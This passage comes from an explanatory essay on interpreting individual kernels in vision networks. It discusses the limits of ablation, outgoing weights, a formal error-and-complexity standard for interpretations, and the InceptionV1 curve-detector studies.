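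The brain regions' responses to 515 photographs were nearly the same from person to person, with noise-corrected correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The networks' selective units matched these responses much less closely. In the best network, the correlation for faces was 0.32 lower than the correlation between people.

Dipani and Ratan Murty then predicted the brain responses from weighted combinations of a network layer's units. They tested whether the category-selective units were necessary for the predictions by removing them all, and whether they were sufficient by using only those units. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient, because the information useful for prediction was spread widely across the layer.

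In this experiment, the researchers fitted the weights that combined the selective units, so the predictions show what information was available in those units, but not how the network's later layers use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task, a stronger claim than the prediction experiment supports.

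Selective units did matter in tests of a network's own recognition. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that zeroing face-selective units harmed recognition differently from zeroing scene-selective units. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision component of a model called Topo-Omni impaired its perception of faces, and artificially exciting face-selective units biased it towards perceiving a face whatever the picture showed. The paper calls these units necessary and sufficient for face perception. The experiments in both papers altered whole groups of units, so they don't show that any single unit was essential. They also don't contradict Dipani and Ratan Murty, who tested whether such units were necessary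 for predicting brain activity.

### What removing a kernel cannot show

If removing a kernel does no damage, another kernel may be doing the same job. Suppose two kernels both have an activation of 1 when a ball is present and 0 otherwise, and a later layer combines them like this:

$$
s=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a_1-a_2)
$$

For a photograph with a ball, $s$ is 1 with both kernels and stays 1 if we remove either one. It falls to 0 only when we remove both. Testing one kernel at a time would suggest that neither matters.

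Training can encourage this kind of backup. Dropout switches off random units during training, so a network does better if it doesn't depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single kernel did much less damage to the worst-affected class. Resistance to ablation can also vary between networks trained with the same technique. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same layout, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

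Later parts of a network may also respond differently after an ablation. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on language models in which researchers removed attention heads, the components that move information between words. Later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input.

Large damage can also be misleading, because setting a channel to zero may put later layers in a state that never occurs normally. Suppose a channel's activation $a$ is about 5 on every image, so it carries almost no information. The next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+a-5)$, where $x$ is a useful signal that ranges from 0 to 4. Normally the result is about $x$. If we set $a$ to zero, the result is always 0, and we might wrongly conclude that the channel carried the information that came from $x$.

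Fixing the channel at its average would avoid this mistake, but Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels this way did more damage to CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. This may be because many kernels output zero on most images. If kernel 300 is one of them, holding it at a small positive average would give later layers weak evidence of a ball in every photograph.

Hu and colleagues compare ablation with experiments on songbirds. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. The immediate disruption may therefore come from upsetting later brain circuits, not from losing a function that only the silenced region could perform. Ablation without retraining resembles the temporary silencing. Bau and colleagues note that researchers compressing networks have removed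 many units and recovered overall accuracy by retraining.

The network we test may depend on a kernel that another network could do without. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training to test whether networks need class-selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks didn't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. This doesn't conflict with the bed kernel result, since a network can come to rely on a selective unit that it didn't have to learn.

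Even when the damage is real, it doesn't show which computation was lost. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a ski resort a score of 7 for "ski resort" and 6 for "mountain". One kernel adds 2 to the ski resort score, and another takes 2 off the mountain score. Removing only the first leaves scores of 5 and 6, and removing only the second leaves 7 and 8. Either removal makes the network answer "mountain", so the wrong answer doesn't show whether the missing kernel raised the ski resort score or lowered the mountain score.

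### Reading the outgoing weights

Recording the two scores instead of the final answer would distinguish these kernels, and sometimes reading their outgoing weights is enough. In networks such as ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's average activations, plus a constant. Suppose a kernel in that layer has an average activation of 5 on a photograph, with a weight of 0.4 for "golden retriever" and −0.2 for "lemon". Removing the kernel lowers the retriever score by 2 and raises the lemon score by 1.

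VGG16 has three more layers between its last convolutional layer and the class scores. After pooling, kernel 300's channel has 7 × 7 = 49 values, each connected to 4,096 units in the next layer. The kernel therefore has 200,704 outgoing weights, all leading to unlabelled units. Lehky and Sejnowski could interpret outgoing connections because those connections led towards outputs with known meanings. For most hidden kernels, interpreting the outgoing weights requires explaining later units first, just as interpreting the incoming weights requires explaining earlier ones.

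A large outgoing weight may also have no effect. If the next unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-10)$, where $a$ is the kernel's activation, and $a$ never exceeds 4, the unit stays at zero despite the weight of 2. We therefore need to know how strongly real images activate the kernel and the units after it.

Measuring correlation is no substitute for removing a kernel. Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021) consider removing units one by one too computationally demanding, so their method, *PCACE*, ranks kernels by how strongly their channels correlate with a class score, after transforming the activations and the score to maximize that correlation. But a kernel that detects dogs' ears could correlate strongly with the retriever score even if all its outgoing weights were zero.

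Outgoing weights are most useful when they lead to a prediction that ablation can test. Suppose they suggest that kernel 300 raises the retriever score, and the kernel responds to balls but not to dogs. Switching it off should then lower the score in photographs of retrievers with tennis balls, but make little difference when there is no ball. If the kernel detected dogs' ears instead, switching it off should lower the score whenever the ears were visible, with or without a ball.

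## What must a rigorous interpretation of a kernel establish?

The prediction about retrievers with and without tennis balls is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. A description of what excites kernel 300 must also be testable. "Round yellow objects" can be tested only after someone decides which images count as round and yellow, and how active the kernel should be on them.

### A rule that predicts the activation

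One way to make this precise is to treat an interpretation as a simple rule that takes an image and predicts the kernel's activation. The standard below is a synthesis of requirements from several papers, none of which states it in this form. Let $f(x)$ be the kernel's activation on image $x$, $g(x)$ the rule's prediction, and $D$ a named collection of images:

$$
E_D(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]}\qquad\text{with}\qquad C(g)\leq c
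$$

The numerator is the average squared error, and the denominator is the variance of the activations. A perfect rule scores 0, and a rule that always predicts the average activation scores 1. $C(g)$ is the rule's complexity, such as the number of features it mentions, and $c$ is the maximum we allow. A person or program must also be able to apply the rule without running the kernel.

Without the limit on complexity, the best rule would be the network itself. Kernel 300's activation depends on about 12 million weights, and a copy of them would predict the activation perfectly but explain nothing. A list of every image in $D$ with its activation would also have no error, but it could not predict the activation for any other image.

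An explanation can fall between a phrase and a full copy. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* reports that sparse paths through a network can approximate a kernel's response well, although a pruned network may still be too large to understand. I don't think $c$ has a natural value, so it is better to report how the error falls as the rule gets longer.

The formula leads to most of the requirements in this table:

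| What an interpretation needs | A failure this prevents |
|---|---|
| A stated question | Someone mistakes a map of one photograph for a description of the kernel |
| A named collection of images | "Tennis balls" works on one collection and fails on another that contains lemons |
| Accuracy over the whole activation range | The rule fits the strongest activations and misses the rest |
| Specificity | "Round objects" fits the balls and lemons but also includes wheels |
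| Completeness | "Tennis balls" leaves out the lemons |
| Correct predictions for edited images | The rule names felt, which only accompanies what the kernel responds to |
| Comparison with rival rules | A rule looks good because nobody tried a better one |
| A reason for choosing this unit | The description fits an arbitrary mixture or a fragment of a feature |
| A separate account of use | Someone assumes that a ball detector must help the network recognise balls |

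Calculating the error requires first choosing the question, $f$, and the collection, $D$. A rule that lacks specificity or completeness has a higher error.

A low average error can hide failures in part of a kernel's activation range. Suppose a kernel has an activation of 10 on 1% of images, 1 on another 20%, and 0 on the rest. A rule that predicts the 10s correctly and gives 0 for everything else has an average error of only 0.2, yet it is wrong about 20 of every 21 images that activate the kernel. Researchers should report the error separately for several ranges of activation.

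The rule must be tested on edited images because some features always appear together in $D$. It has to predict the results of many edits, since very different images can give a kernel the same activation. The choice of unit also matters because a channel may need a longer rule than a direction in the same layer. How the network uses the kernel needs separate evidence because $f$ doesn't depend on the later layers.

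### Green, or green texture?

To see how these requirements work together, suppose a kernel is active on 100 of 1,000 image patches. The rule "green" covers 90 of the active patches, but it also covers 210 inactive ones. A second rule, "green texture", covers 88 active patches and only 7 inactive ones.

| Rule | Patches covered | Active patches covered | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
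| Green | 300 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 90/310 = 0.29 |
| Green texture | 95 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 88/107 = 0.82 |

On the active patches alone, "green" is a slightly better interpretation than the alternative, because it fits 90 of them rather than 88. Including the inactive patches reverses that preference, because the kernel is active on only two of the 205 smooth green patches.

An overlap of 0.82 still doesn't prove that texture makes the difference. Perhaps nearly all the textured green patches show leaves or grass, while the smooth ones show painted walls. "Foliage" would then fit about as well as "green texture". We can separate the rules by editing patches:

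| Edit | "Green" predicts | "Green texture" predicts | "Foliage" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth out the texture of an active patch, keeping its colour | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Add a woven texture to a smooth green wall | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Replace leaves with green knitted wool | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Turn leaves brown, keeping their pattern of light and dark | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

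Smoothing an active patch is the most direct way to test whether the kernel detects "green" or "green texture". We can also add texture to the wall and compare the kernel's activation before and after. A kernel that detects green should activate both times, while one that detects green texture should activate only after the edit.

Smoothing also lowers a patch's contrast, which could itself reduce the activation. A control would lower the contrast by the same amount but keep the texture visible. If the kernel stays active on the control but not on the smoothed patch, texture is the better explanation.

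Even if every edit favoured "green texture", the rule would be incomplete. It misses 12 active patches, ten of which aren't green. If those ten all showed yellow grass, we should widen the rule's range of colours, but if they showed car wheels, the kernel might be polysemantic. The counts also record activation only as on or off, so the rule doesn't yet predict whether coarse or fine texture activates the kernel more strongly.

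### Ten curve detectors

Probably the most thorough published attempt to explain individual kernels concerns ten in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, made four claims about them:

- Curves activate the kernels, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- The kernels respond to many kinds of curve, regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
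- They have no meaningful second function.
- Together they cover every orientation.

The researchers chose curves partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and the layer is close enough to the input to trace every connection back to it. This makes curves a favourable case, so success with them wouldn't show that the same methods work on kernel 300.

Activation maximisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety among the images. They then examined the full range of kernel 379's responses to photographs. The kernel is active in only 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves at its preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Before the ReLU, values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than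 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

Many of the photographs that activated the kernel most strongly showed clocks, so the kernel might have been detecting clocks rather than curves. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives its exact contribution to the kernel's value before the ReLU. They then made pictures of what the contributing channels respond to, and the pictures showed the curves in each photograph.

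Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation and unrelated images. Strong activations matched the first two categories well. But strong activations are very rare, and most of the images he classed as curves activated the kernel weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. They did not report recall because such errors would dominate it.

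They instead measured how much each category contributed to the kernel's average activation, which gives strong activations more weight. If 90 images each have an activation of 1 and 10 images each have an activation of 9, both groups contribute 90 to the total, although the first has nine times as many images. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average activation.

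That leaves 45% for images with other labels. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that these were labelling errors or noisy images that made the kernel misfire. When they looked at pictures of the kernel's inputs, they found faint curves in many of these images. I find this plausible but partly circular, because it uses the kernel's own inputs to correct the labels meant to test it. A second person's labels would have been better evidence.

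The experiments with drawings are more convincing. The researchers varied the orientation and curvature of artificial curves, and some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. They also drew angles to test a rival explanation, that the kernels respond to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activated a kernel when one side lined up with part of the kernel's preferred curve, and the activation rose as the corner became rounder. This supports the interpretation that the kernels detect curves, and explains why some angles produce a weak response.

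### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network builds these kernels. An earlier layer has simpler curve detectors. A mixed3b kernel has positive weights for those with a similar orientation, arranged along the path of its preferred curve, and negative weights for those with opposing orientations. Later kernels for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the mixed3b curve detectors.

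If this account is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, and its artificial kernels responded approximately like the trained ones to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, says that the reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program filled in the weights.

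This program comes close to the rule $g$ in the formula. It generates a network's many weights from short instructions, and the length of those instructions is a reasonable measure of complexity. The program is also strong evidence for the account it implements, because a mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

The comparison used drawings, though, so $D$ did not include photographs. The hand-built version was also less robust to colour and texture than the original. Because different weights could produce similar responses, the reconstruction alone can't show how the trained network produces them. That evidence has to come from the patterns the researchers found in the trained weights.

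### What the curve studies left unexplained

Short lines at right angles to a curve make the kernels slightly more active, an effect the researchers call combing. A rule that predicts activation from the curve alone will therefore be wrong on some images. The researchers considered several explanations for combing, including wheel spokes, clock markings and a shortcut in how the network builds curve detectors, but had no reason to prefer one.

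The kernels are also fragile. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. Describing a kernel as detecting "a curve at this orientation" doesn't explain these jumps. Olah and colleagues also say they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights and can't rule out a rare second cause of activation.

The claim about orientations also needs qualifying, because the ten kernels leave two large gaps, which the double curve detectors partly fill. Gorton later found directions in the same layer that respond to some of the missing orientations. The original description of kernel 379 can still be right, but the list of ten kernels did not fully describe how the layer represents curves.

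*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether single directions are the right units of interpretation. It uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which one feature can be a small group of directions, called a block. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family. The paper argues that both the original kernels and a sparse autoencoder's features split this single feature into pieces.

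A simplified layer shows how this could work. Suppose it represents a curve at angle $\theta$ with two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A kernel that prefers the angle $\varphi$ can then compute:

$$
\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos\varphi\cos\theta+\sin\varphi\sin\theta\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta-\varphi)\big)
$$

Ten kernels with different values of $\varphi$ would look like ten detectors, but they would all depend on the same two numbers. The block also contained a component like $\cos 2\theta$, which doesn't change when a curve rotates by 180 degrees. This could explain why curve detectors in earlier layers respond to two opposite orientations.

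I don't think this refutes the earlier work, because a rule for kernel 379 can predict its activation whether or not the kernel belongs to a larger unit. But one description of the block may be enough to explain how the network represents curves, instead of ten descriptions of kernels and more for the gaps.

### Making claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too much on pictures that feel convincing. They ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, compare results with a baseline, measure effects instead of only displaying them, and run human studies to test whether an explanation helps. They suggest being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it seems.

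They show how to improve a weak hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to test. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but finding a few would mean little unless we knew how many to expect by chance. A better version is that removing selective neurons will lower accuracy.

Their strongest version uses curves as an example. If single neurons matter, removing a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on images with round objects, and removing a more selective neuron should lower it more. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing a curve direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons does.

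This is much better than the first version because it includes a rival and describes results that would count against each side. But I don't think the two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos say they do. Both remove something, so both test whether it is necessary. They would also need to remove similar amounts of activity, since removing a direction that carries more activity could do more damage for that reason alone.

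The hypothesis is also about how the network uses the kernel. A kernel can respond only to curves even if removing it does no harm, perhaps because other kernels compensate. An equally strong hypothesis about what kernel 300 responds to would be that painting a tennis ball grey cuts the kernel's activation by at least half, while removing the ball's felt changes the activation by less than a tenth.

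Olah and colleagues agree that claims should be falsifiable, but propose testing them on small groups of connected kernels. Someone who understands such a group should be able to predict what happens when the weights between its kernels are edited. In Olah's example, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals. The dispute with Leavitt and Morcos is therefore more about whether single neurons are worth studying than about whether claims should be testable.

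Hu and colleagues set out broader principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism. Every result depends on how researchers measured it, so the measurement is part of the evidence. The choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis, as the dispute over curves illustrates. They also cite work on sparse autoencoders in which separate training runs produced different individual features, but the larger subspaces containing them were reproducible.

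A layer may contain information that doesn't affect the output, and a component may affect the output without our knowing what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. This test is stricter than checking whether accuracy falls.

The remaining principles concern how components depend on one another and what stays the same across networks. Experiments on mice show why dependence between components needs its own test. During a delay before the mouse moves, activity in one region on both sides of its brain predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed that each side could restore the other.

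Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1. This is some evidence that the result carries over to other networks, but they describe it as anecdotal.

Hu and colleagues don't expect a study to follow all their principles, or to follow them in a fixed order. The same goes for the nine requirements above. A paper can limit itself to what excites a kernel, as long as it doesn't claim to have explained what the network uses the kernel for.

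### When a looser explanation is enough

Cammarata and colleagues themselves argue that most kernels don't need this much work. They say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that an optimised image and a set of photographs together are strong evidence of what a kernel does. Olah and colleagues also defend qualitative work, pointing out that the discovery of cells began with drawings of what people saw through a microscope.

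A loose explanation can be enough if it only has to suggest what to check next. The Grad-CAM maps for doctors and nurses didn't establish which features of a face the network used, but they led the researchers to check the training images. If the researchers had guessed wrong, they would have lost some time, but that check would probably have exposed the mistake.

The argument from first glances is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had to check their first impression of curves to know it was right. Other first impressions have been wrong. A kernel in the layer after mixed3b seemed to detect upward curves, but it also responded to two other angles, which was puzzling. Photographs then showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. A rigorous explanation is most valuable when nobody will check the guess later, or when someone wants to claim that a kernel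 never responds to a certain thing.

The time required is the strongest practical objection. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on their ten kernels but spent months. If that meant three months, studying VGG16's 4,224 kernels at the same rate would take over a century. This estimate is too pessimistic for early layers, where many kernels belong to families of similar detectors. An explanation of one curve detector, for example, largely applies to the others after a rotation. By 2020, Olah's group believed it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers, but it had not studied most of them as closely as the curve detectors.

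Labelling images is easier than thinking of the rival rules and making images that separate them. Sorting 800 images for every kernel in VGG16 would take about 3.4 million labels. At five seconds each, that is around 4,700 hours of work, which a modest team could finish in a year. A program that draws arcs and angles was enough to separate the rival rules for curves. For kernel 300, someone would first have to suspect that felt, colour and outline were separate possibilities, then make realistic balls that vary in each one while everything else stays the same.
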